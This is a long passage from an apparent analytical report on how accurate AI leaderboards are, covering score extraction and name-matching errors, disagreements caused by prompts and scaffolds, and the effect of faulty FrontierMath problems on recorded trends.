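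A copied number also comes without a record of the decisions behind it. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) traces a 100-fold error in a database of battery materials to a curator's reading of an ambiguous unit. People who later trained models on the data saw a number in a standard unit and could not tell that anyone had interpreted the original.

### Citations that do not support the claim

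Researchers have also checked whether papers cited in medical journals support the claims attached to them. One early study found a paper that attached the right number to the wrong thing, referring to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of citations had an error and 11.9% had a major error, meaning roughly that the source did not support the claim at all. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations and estimated that 16.9% had an error and 8.0% had a major one.

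The apparent improvement comes from a change in the arithmetic. A paper cites each source 1.56 times on average, and many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of sources. In the update, Baethge and Jergas divided by the number of citations, estimating it where a study hadn't reported it. The original 28 studies give 17.0% when recalculated this way, and the error rate shows no trend over time. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, which also counts errors per citation, reports 14.5%.

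The individual studies vary so much that Baethge and Jergas expect a new one to find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Part of the total also depends on convention, because many studies count it as an error when an author cites a review instead of the original research, even if the claim is true. A leaderboard entry that cites another leaderboard has the same defect, which makes it harder to check.

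Even a paper that discusses database error rates can misreport one. Caspi and colleagues cite the check of EcoCyc and the *Candida* database for an error rate "between 1.4% and 1.58%", but 1.58% is the overall average, and the rate for the *Candida* database was 1.82%. Peter Karp co-wrote both papers.

### What carries over to AI leaderboards

Error rates are lowest in databases where trained people read the source and record where each fact came from, and highest for labels that software inferred and other databases copied. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. They are still a better guide than subject matter for judging which rates might apply elsewhere.

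Only some leaderboards have trained curators. Epoch AI has research staff, Papers With Code relied on volunteers, and Every Eval Ever is in between. Reading a benchmark score takes less training than working out what an enzyme does, which is a reason to expect fewer errors. But knowing that Anthropic gave two models the same name takes expertise, and AI companies release new models much faster than biologists rename proteins.

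Many curated databases link to their sources, but not all do. Links such as Epoch AI's make it possible to find errors, but somebody still has to follow them. The FLAP values, for example, could always be traced to a patent.

The comparison with protein databases fails most often on *automatic inference*. A compiler normally copies a benchmark score instead of predicting it from a similar model's score, so the 63% mislabelling rate that Schnoes and colleagues found for one group of enzymes is almost no guide to the accuracy of an ordinary leaderboard entry. The exception is a score that a compiler inferred from a related model, like the one AI Stats lists for GPT 5 Pro, because the same procedure mislabelled the enzymes. A forecaster should drop such entries before fitting anything.

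Copying between databases is at least as common among leaderboards as in biology. Most benchmarks in Epoch's index depend on outside scores, and other sites copy from Epoch. Even when a database publishes corrections, as Every Eval Ever does, copies that people have already downloaded keep the errors. Agreement between two leaderboards should count as confirmation only if their scores come from separate test runs.

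A reasonable first guess is that 1% to 4% of entries belong to the wrong model, version or benchmark when a leaderboard's staff copy scores from linked tables. The rate could plausibly be 5% to 8% where volunteers enter the data or model names are ambiguous, which is similar to the rates for compounds in drug databases and for names in curated bacterial genomes. The citation studies are a poor basis for a higher guess, because judging whether a paper supports an argument is much harder than finding a score in a table.

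## How accurate are AI leaderboards compiled from papers and reports?

Error rates from medicine and biology are only a rough guide to AI leaderboards, which have different compilers and their own naming problems. There is some direct evidence, much of it from researchers trying to automate leaderboard compilation, who found mistakes in existing leaderboards while preparing correct answers to test their software against.

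### What volunteers recorded at Papers With Code

*AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), co-written by one of the creators of Papers With Code, describes copying results into the site by hand as laborious and error-prone. The program it presents, also called AxCell, partly automated the work. A contributor selected a table cell, the program suggested five leaderboards where the number might belong, and the contributor chose one.

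Kardas and colleagues tested these suggestions on 287 results from 56 papers about speech recognition and image segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions). When the program used all its sources of information, its top suggestion was right for 67% of the speech results and 72% of the image results. Its five suggestions included the right leaderboard for 81% of the speech results and 97% of the image results. For the other 19% of speech results, a contributor who trusted the list would have added a correct number to the wrong leaderboard.

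*Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports that many volunteer-made leaderboards are incomplete and that some contain incorrect information. It gives one example but no error rate. Papers With Code lacked three of the six main results from a 2018 language-processing paper, those for finding names in German, Spanish and Dutch text. It also listed the paper's result for splitting sentences into phrases under the wrong dataset, the Penn Treebank, which the 2018 paper had used for labelling parts of speech. One example can't show how common such mistakes were, and Şahinuç and colleagues may have picked this one because it had several.

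Researchers nevertheless used Papers With Code's records as correct answers when developing extraction software. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) reviewed the datasets built from the site for this purpose. SciREX was the only one with records that someone had corrected by hand. With the others, a program that extracted a paper's results correctly could lose points because a volunteer had recorded them wrongly.

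The site is gone, but Coursera notes that its data remains public under a licence that allows reuse. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds the old tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Volunteers can no longer fix entries on the original site, so anyone who downloads the tables probably also gets mistakes like the misfiled phrase-splitting result.

In May 2026, a Hugging Face employee launched a successor to Papers with Code at a new address. According to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026), users submit papers and AI adds the tags, code links and evaluation results. The site had about 3,000 results after a week. Niels was checking them himself at launch, but that will be hard to sustain if the site grows as large as the original. Its accuracy will then depend mainly on how well the AI extracts results from papers.

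### How researchers grade extraction software

The usual standard is exact match, under which an extracted result counts as correct only if every field is right. For most programs, the fields are the task, dataset, metric and score. *Precision* is the share of extracted results that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the paper's results that the program extracted correctly. F1 combines the two:

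$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The volunteers' record of the 2018 paper can be graded in the same way. If they got the other two results right, two of their three entries were correct, for a precision of 67%. They would then have correctly recorded two of the paper's six results, for a recall of 33% and an F1 of 44%.

In this case a third of the entries are wrong and the rest of the shortfall in F1 comes from missing results, so an F1 of 44% doesn't mean that 56% of the entries are wrong. Precision is more useful to a forecaster who wants an error rate, because it describes only the entries that are in the database.

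AxCell can also work without a contributor. It sorts a paper's tables by type and labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, a model or something else. It then links each number to a known leaderboard, using words from the table, the caption and the rest of the paper, before discarding other researchers' models and keeping the best score for each leaderboard. On a set of language-processing papers, it had an F1 of 25.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier program. When Kardas and colleagues checked only the three fields other than the score, the F1 was 61.9%.

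These figures pool all the results in the test set. Averaging each paper's score instead can give a very different answer. When Timmer and colleagues repeated one of Şahinuç and colleagues' experiments, recall was 47.5% when averaged across papers but 34.9% when all results were pooled. The gap suggests that the software did worse on papers with many results.

### Reading a number and filing it correctly

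Şahinuç and colleagues didn't trust the answer keys made by volunteers, so they built their own, SciLead. They went through 43 language-processing papers by hand and recorded the best result for every combination of task, dataset and metric. They made 27 leaderboards from the combinations that had results from at least three papers. They then tested several language models against SciLead, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did best.

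*METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) uses the same 43 papers and records all 3,568 results, including those for weaker methods. Its test is harder because a program must fill in six fields, including separate ones for the training and test datasets. It must also identify whether each result is for a baseline (an existing method used for comparison), the paper's main method or a variation of that method.

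| Program | Test | Names supplied in advance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell | Papers With Code | All | 37.4% | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| AxCell | SciLead | All | 32.6% | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SciLead | All | 56.0% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SciLead | Some | 40.6% | 39.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MetaLead | All | 46.6% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| o4-mini | MetaLead | None | 37.2% | 28.0% | 30.0% |

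The last two rows show the best F1 scores on MetaLead, with and without a list of names. SciLead and MetaLead scores are averages across papers.

On SciLead, GPT-4 Turbo was worst at extracting scores, with an F1 of 69%, compared with between 87% and 91% each for tasks, datasets and metrics. Şahinuç and colleagues examined 58 faulty scores from the five papers where it did worst. It had confused 19 results with values from another table, for example by swapping results from the development set (the questions researchers use while building a system) and the test set (those they keep for the final test). It had confused another 18 with material in the appendix and missed the remaining 21.

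The results on MetaLead are almost the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, found 99% of the numbers it should have found, and 88% of the numbers it returned were in the answer key, but fewer than half of its complete entries were right. The difference is probably that a program has to choose each paper's best result for SciLead but extract all of the results for MetaLead. Without that choice, reading the numbers is easy, and most of the errors come from attaching them to the wrong description.

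Some of those errors would do little harm on a leaderboard. For example, some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" where others wrote "CoNLL-2003 English", and exact match treats these as different. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the wrong experiment type for 27% of the entries it otherwise got right. If that field were left out of the scoring, its precision would have been roughly 64%. People find the type hard to judge too, because authors can be inconsistent. One paper describes a method as a baseline in the text but labels it "Ours" in the results table.

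A more worrying error occurred when Şahinuç and colleagues left some names off the list they gave the models. A model sometimes chose a similar name from the list instead of adding a new one, and in one case it filed results for the English version of CoNLL-2003 under the German version. Similarly, when a benchmark's makers release a new version, its name isn't on a leaderboard's list yet, so software may file the first results under the old version. Forecasters would be especially likely to notice the effect, because developers often test their newest models on the newest benchmarks.

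The models in these tests are well behind the best ones in late 2026, so the results probably understate what software can do now. Better models will still make errors when papers are unclear. In *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy hand-labeled 200 papers with their results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. The target metric was top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right. Extraction errors came from ambiguous references to the dataset, results that appeared only in tables, and papers that didn't report top-1 accuracy. The name "ImageNet" alone can mean any of several yearly editions and more than one task.

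### A check of 40 records

The results look much better when software has a narrower job and people judge its output. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to collect published results for only four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The resulting database, LLMEvalDB, has 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. Two doctoral students checked 40 records, each from a different paper, against the originals.

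| Field | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Model | 100% |
| Metric | 100% |
| Score | 98.8% |
| Dataset | 95% |
| Number of worked examples in the prompt | 95% |
| Prompting method | 86.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 80 judgements, two for each record, so 98.8% would mean that one student marked one score as wrong. If errors in different fields are independent, about 94% of records have the right model, dataset, metric and score, but only 77% also have both prompt settings right.

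The 94% looks better than the results on SciLead and MetaLead for several reasons. The students could accept a differently worded name that meant the same thing. The software had only four models to recognise, none of which is easy to mistake for another company's. The check covered only records already in the database, so it couldn't reveal missing ones. A blank field also counted as correct if the paper didn't contain the information, which was common. The prompting method is blank in 30% of records, and the number of examples is blank in half.

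Forty records are also too few to measure a low error rate. If 7% of the model names in the database were wrong, a sample of 40 would still contain no errors about one time in 18. The 5% error rate for datasets is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%.

Compilers will use such software anyway because it saves time and money. Experts took almost eight minutes to record the results from one table, which would be about 350 hours for all 2,694 tables. GPT-4o took a day and cost less than $500.

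### Matching the names

After extraction comes entity matching. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, measured the accuracy of this step separately, which makes theirs the most direct evidence on misattribution in a large AI leaderboard. Their system takes the results in Every Eval Ever, adds descriptions of the models and benchmarks, and puts everything under standard names. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. (The abstract of the same paper gives 101,843.)

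The matcher compares each name with a table of known aliases and stops at the first match:

1. It looks for the name exactly as written.
2. It ignores capitals and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" become the same name.
3. It removes certain endings, such as those that show a model's file format or how far someone has compressed it. The list of endings is deliberately short, because removing too much would merge models that are really different.
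4. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review.

Reuel and colleagues hand-checked the matcher's decisions on random samples of 200 models, 200 benchmarks and 200 metrics. The matcher was correct for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics.

None of these percentages is possible with a sample of exactly 200, because each item would count for half a percentage point. For models, the nearest possible values are 98.0% and 98.5%. Reuel and colleagues may have excluded some items, such as names that matched nothing, but they don't explain the denominator. If it was close to 200, the margin of error is about 6 points for benchmarks and 5 for metrics, so benchmark matching was still clearly worse than model matching.

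Models are easier to identify than benchmarks because public catalogues already list them under standard identifiers. A benchmark may have subsets, translations and several versions, and may also be part of a larger suite. In one of Reuel and colleagues' worked examples, the system correctly files a score under GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, but attaches a description of the full 448-question GPQA set.

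Matching errors can go in either direction. A *false merge* treats two things as one. If software merges the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dates the result to June 2024, the October version's scores will appear four months too early. If it merges two benchmarks, scores on different questions will look comparable. Some disagreements between sources in the Evaluation Cards data may come from false merges of this kind.

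A *false split* records one model or benchmark as two. Splitting a model divides its scores between two names, so an item response model estimates its ability twice, with less evidence each time. Splitting a benchmark hides that two groups of models took the same test, which makes it harder to place them on one scale. It also makes fewer results appear independently confirmed.

For a frontier series, false merges are more dangerous than false splits, because a merge can put a record score on the wrong date, while a split mostly wastes information. Reuel and colleagues don't report how many of their errors were merges rather than splits, so we can't treat the 22.6% error rate for benchmarks as the share that would mislead a forecaster.

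Some merges are intentional. The system files the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o under plain "GPT-4o" and keeps the version date in a separate field, so all of GPT-4o's scores are in one place. But a forecaster who ignores that field and uses the model's original release date, May 2024, will date the November version's scores six months early.

If the three accuracy rates applied to every result and errors were independent, only 66% of results would have the right model, benchmark and metric. The true share could be much higher. Reuel and colleagues sampled names rather than results, so a benchmark with one result counted as much as MMLU-Pro, which has 5,079. Common names are probably easier to match, since their aliases are more likely to be in the table. But the team acknowledges that it refined the matching rules on the same data it used for the test, so accuracy will probably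 be lower for models and benchmarks outside that data.

The 1.7% error rate for models falls within the 1% to 4% range that biology databases suggested for careful compilers, but the rates for benchmarks and metrics are far higher. In the drug databases, curators most often got the compound wrong, which corresponds to the model. Here the benchmark and metric are wrong more often, so anyone checking leaderboard entries should look at the benchmark's version and subset at least as carefully as the model's name.

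### What nobody has measured in these studies

None of these studies compared a random sample of entries from Papers With Code or Epoch AI's hub with the original sources. Park and colleagues came closest, but the 40 records they checked came from their own research database. Şahinuç and colleagues examined Papers With Code directly but published only one example. Reuel and colleagues tested names, but a correctly matched name can still be listed with the wrong score.

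Error rates for the leaderboards that forecasters use most are inferred from those of other databases. This matters most for entries copied from developers' reports, such as some in Epoch's index. When a site produces its own results, as Artificial Analysis does, there is no outside paper to check them against, so an auditor would need the site's test records.

A useful audit could be small. If checkers found six errors in 300 randomly chosen entries, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Park and colleagues' experts needed eight minutes per table, so at that rate one person could check 300 entries from different tables in about a week.

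## Why do correctly copied scores for the same model and benchmark disagree?

LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with evaluation code written at Berkeley and 48.8 with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in how the two programs worded their prompts and extracted the model's answers.

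Every MMLU question has four answer choices, lettered A to D. A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so a program can find the model's choice without having it write anything. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the four letters. The harness at that time compared the probabilities of the four full answers, including both letter and text, so a wrong answer could win because its wording was more common. The Berkeley prompt also included the question's subject, which the harness's prompt left out.

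A bug in how the harness split text into tokens, the word fragments that models read, may have contributed. A user blamed it in a 2023 forum post, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, and expected a later version of the harness to raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

The low score became widely known because a popular leaderboard used the harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the leaderboard as a wrapper that ran EleutherAI's harness on spare computing power and displayed the results. Anyone who copied 48.8 from the leaderboard copied it correctly. Every Eval Ever stores both scores as valid records, and Batzner and colleagues use the metadata to show why the scores differ.

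Model developers also used non-standard prompts for MMLU, as Google did when it presented Gemini Ultra. Partly for that reason, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) ran models with the same simple prompts and published every prompt and answer. The choice of prompt can matter even more than it did for LLaMA. Masters and colleagues list a gap of up to 24.6 points on MMLU between the best and worst prompt templates for Mistral's models.

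### How often reported scores disagree

Newer models have the same problem. In their audit of 101,955 results from June 2026, Reuel and colleagues found three scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The scores ranged from 84.7% on the aggregator LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis.

Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, which leaves about 900 pairs with results from several. Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points for a percentage score. Of the pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% had such a disagreement, but the share was 51.9% (94 of 181) among metric groups. A metric group is one model's scores on one metric of one benchmark from at least two organisations.

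The two percentages differ so much because the 7.2% is a share of about 900 pairs, while the 51.9% is a share of only 181 comparable groups. Many pairs have no comparable scores, because organisations that test a model on the same benchmark may report different metrics or subsets. The 181 groups belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 pairs had nothing to compare, and the 7.2% counts all of them as free of disagreement. About 65 pairs did disagree, which is at least 36% of those that could have. The 51.9% is higher still because one pair can contribute several groups.

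The figures for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fit this explanation. There, 166 models had results from several organisations, and Reuel and colleagues flagged six. If all 166 had comparable scores, they would make up most of the 181 groups, and the overall rate could not be close to 52%.

The 51.9% is therefore the right starting point for a forecaster estimating how often two organisations disagree about the same measurement. It is still a rough estimate, because 181 groups is a small sample and people may be more likely to retest a model when its first score looks odd.

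The 5% cutoff also doesn't account for sampling noise, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Two runs with identical settings would then differ by more than five points about 23% of the time. Real models vary less, since they get some questions right every time and others wrong every time. But on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, two extra correct answers are enough to exceed the cutoff. The cutoff is too lenient for large tests. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a three-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but the audit wouldn't flag it.

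Other scores may disagree because they belong to different models. On MMLU-Pro, the audit lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, the largest with 90 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the name matcher may have treated two sizes as one model.

When a difference is real, the records seldom show what caused it. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the temperature and the maximum answer length, which they consider the minimum needed to rerun a test. For tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both a developer and an outsider had tested a model on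 the same benchmark, the developers' records contained neither temperature nor maximum answer length, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average.

### What Epoch AI found when it retested models

Epoch AI retests many models whose developers have already published scores, so it can find disagreements that most compilers cannot. It scored the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, ten points below Anthropic's 65%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. If Epoch's 3-point margin is one standard error, as in its charts, and Anthropic ran the test once, the gap is about 2.2 times the combined standard error. Both organisations used the same questions, so the true uncertainty about the gap is smaller and a difference in settings is more likely.

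The gap was larger for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch, which created the benchmark, got about 10% when it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025. The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's announcement had included a lower score of at most 10%, and the higher one probably required far more computing power. OpenAI had also adjusted the model before releasing it, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set.

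The results for a smaller model, o3-mini, show how much the conditions can matter. At its highest effort setting, it solved 11% of the problems in Epoch's test. OpenAI reported 20% when the model had eight attempts at each problem, and 32% when it could run calculations in the programming language Python. The run with the highest score also involved much longer reasoning than the public could get from the model. A database with fields for only the model, benchmark and score could correctly record any of these numbers. (None of them is directly comparable with scores on the current FrontierMath, because Epoch has since corrected the benchmark.)

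Which score to use depends on the forecast. OpenAI's 25% is evidence of what the company could achieve in December 2024 with a large computing budget, while Epoch's 10% shows what a customer could get four months later. Either score could be used in a trend, but a series that switches between them will show a false rise or fall.

Epoch's newer results can also disagree with its older ones. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Models work through a scaffold, a program that lets them read files, run commands and see the results. According to the version history in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, on 12 February 2026 Epoch made major upgrades to the scaffold, the software environments and the limits on text length. It then retested key models, and their performance improved significantly. Epoch's default graph now shows only results since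 the upgrade.

Epoch handled this well, but people who reuse its data could still make mistakes. A table downloaded in January 2026 has lower scores for the same models. Because Epoch retested only key models, a forecaster who uses old scores for the others will see an apparent jump in performance caused by Epoch's software.

### How far settings alone move scores and ranks

Masters and colleagues isolated the effect of scoring by rescoring existing model outputs under different rules.

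| Benchmark | What the model does | What changed | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes short programs | Software that extracts and tests the program | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | Answers science questions | Method of extracting the answer | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp | Finds facts on the web | Fixed matching rules or an AI judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench | Serves customers using software tools | Whether the final database or the sequence of actions must be right | 16.9 points |
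| MLE-Bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | Whether success means beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 points |

Scoring rules can give much more varied results for an agent's long record of actions than for a short answer. On τ-bench, the choice of rule reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, the same submissions scored 34.2% when success meant beating the median and 13.3% when it meant a gold medal, but this gap is less worrying than it looks because a careful compiler would record the two scores as separate metrics. Masters and colleagues needed benchmarks that already had rival scoring rules, so the shifts in the table may not be typical.

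Agents sometimes produce no answer, and testers have to decide how to count that. GPT-4o submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it used a scaffold called SWE-agent, and for four when it used another, Agentless. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing answers count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are left out. The model was the same, so most of the gap therefore comes from the scaffold. Masters and colleagues also examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

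In Tau2-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the model being tested serves a customer played by another AI model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed only this simulated customer, from Claude Sonnet 4 to the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and GLM-4.5-Air's score on retail tasks rose from 57.0% to 80.7%. The paper tested four models on three types of task with three simulated customers. For all 12 pairings of model and task type, the score was highest with Sonnet 5 as the customer. If testers keep switching to newer simulated customers, scores may rise even if the models being tested don't improve.

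Chang and colleagues also ran into the problem when they collected published scores to compare with their own. On Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 in an NVIDIA report but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The owner had replaced the judge and 54 questions in February 2026, which may explain part of the gap. The disagreement was smaller for Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 2025, where their three sources ranged from 89.5 to 92.9, a difference of about one problem.

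Multiple-choice tests look safe in the table above only because the models' answers stayed the same. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) changed how the questions were presented. It tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 3,679 questions from four benchmarks in 26 configurations. In 24 of these, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the models wrote their answers. In the other two, a program compared the probabilities of the options, as the harnesses did with LLaMA. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, scored anywhere from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four models came first at least once, including Mixtral 8x7B, which was 11th in the reference configuration.

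Two of these four winners hardly count, because Llama 3.3 70B came first only once, by one question, and Mixtral only once, by three. Both wins were also in the configurations that compared probabilities, which some people consider unsuitable for chat models. In the other 24 configurations, Gemma 4 31B won 16 times and Qwen3 14B won eight, usually by a wide margin. Even in these, labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to put Qwen first, whatever the order of the options.

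Parupudi also argues that stable questions don't support the ranking. On questions where neither model's result changed across the 26 configurations, adjacent models were practically tied. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions met that condition, depending on the pair. A single configuration in which a model does badly can disqualify most of the questions it normally gets right. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the best proprietary models' results may vary less across configurations.

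### When one party runs every model the same way

Many of these gaps would matter less if a single organisation tested every model in the same way. If an awkward prompt lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, and a trend line moves down without changing its slope. Artificial Analysis and Epoch work roughly this way when they run tests themselves. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it runs all models through one simple scaffold, Terminus-2, instead of the scaffolds their developers built.

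Some of the evidence supports this reply. On telecom tasks in Tau2-Bench, changing the simulated customer moved scores by as much as 20 points, but Chang and colleagues found the four models in the same order each time. On retail tasks, however, switching the simulated customer from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3's by only 7.3. A forecaster can't correct for this difference by shifting every score by the same amount.

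Sometimes a setting lowers one model's score without affecting the others. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models. One benchmark's software stopped every model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons first, so it reached a line break before answering, and the software recorded a blank. None of the other nine models had this problem. Letting Qwen3.6 finish, and removing its reasoning before scoring, raised its score by 85.9 points.

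When Berriche and colleagues ran all 10 models through a standard harness, nine of them moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. They don't present their harness as the correct one, since several of its rules have reasonable alternatives. Epoch's uniform rules can also produce a misleading score, as they did when Yi-34B-Chat put its answers in the wrong format. Anyone who reads the answers will spot the problem, but in a table of scores the model looks very weak.

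If a tester keeps a setup fixed for years, limits on answer length that suited the models of 2024 may cut off later models that reason for longer. Upgrading the setup fixes this, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless the tester reruns the older models, and developers may have withdrawn some of them by then.

With a shared scaffold, a model may also score well below its best. OpenAI's result for o3-mini with Python was almost three times Epoch's. A forecast based on scores from a standard setup can therefore predict that AI will gain an ability later than it does. Epoch also has no results of its own for models that a company uses only internally, because outside testers can't run them.

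Using a uniform setup also doesn't help when models have already seen the test, because a model that remembers a solution has an advantage in any scaffold. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that all the models it checked had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training, and that this exposure made success more likely.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have become too high to tell the best models apart. In September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed its top three at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all with the same scaffold. First and third differ by four tasks out of 500, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

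## What happens to recorded scores when a benchmark is corrected?

Some benchmarks turn out to have faulty questions, and FrontierMath is a recent and extreme case. It contains several hundred original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI divides them into a base set (Tiers 1–3) and a harder Tier 4.

Until 2026, Epoch AI believed that few FrontierMath problems were faulty. When experts reviewed a random sample a second time, they found errors in about 5% of the problems, a rate Epoch AI compared to ImageNet's, the image recognition test. The estimate at FrontierMath's release was 7%, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) assumed 10% to be safe.

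An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released version 2 (v2) on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
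| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share of v1 affected | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Unless the two reviews used very different standards, the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors, which is understandable when one problem can take days to solve. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which describes an AI auditor and its use on 168 benchmarks, argues that human annotators can't reliably catch unstated assumptions and fragile grading rules. An error rate based only on human review of very hard problems is therefore better treated as a minimum.

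### How faulty problems flatten a trend

Most copying and matching errors change one entry at a time. For example, a bug once made Epoch run GPT-5 at medium effort instead of high, and the correct high-effort score on Tiers 1–3 was 27%, not 25%. But a faulty problem can count against every model that attempts it.

Suppose that a share *u* of the problems is unanswerable, and that a model solves a share *a* of the others. Then

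$$\text{recorded score} = (1-u)\,a$$

If 30% of the problems are unanswerable, the effect is as follows:

| Share of sound problems solved | Recorded score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 18 |
| 90% | 63% | 27 |
| 100% | 70% | 30 |

A true rise from 60% to 90% appears as a rise from 42% to 63%, or 21 points instead of 30. All models lose the same fraction of their scores, so the strongest lose the most points. As the best models approach the 70% ceiling, their scores level off, and a forecaster may conclude that progress has stalled.

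The distortion is worse for an item response model that doesn't allow for the ceiling. These models work with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the example, the true odds rise sixfold, from 1.5 to 9, but the recorded odds rise only 2.4-fold, from 0.72 to 1.7.

Epoch AI may have run into such a ceiling in October 2025, when it pooled 127 runs on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 to find out how many existing models could solve. Of these, 165 (57%) were solved in at least one run. A second run of GPT-5 raised the share it had solved at least once by 5.4 points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch guessed that all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited runs. Of the remaining 30 points, it allowed 10 for errors and attributed the other 20 to difficulty.

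The later review found errors in 43% of Tier 1–3 problems, the same share that no run had solved. The close match is partly luck, because models can sometimes get credit for a faulty problem and some of the sound problems were probably too hard for them. Still, errors probably explain far more than 10 points of the shortfall.

Epoch was also projecting that the top score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. If models could solve only the sound problems, the top score on v1 could not have exceeded about 57%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on the day of the release that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of v2.

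In January 2026, Epoch AI made a smaller repair after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth 2.1 points. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 as the models that had solved either problem or did so after the repair. All five are from OpenAI and were among the strongest at the time. Two of them solved both problems and could gain up to 4.2 points, while models outside the five gained nothing.

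### How far the scores rose

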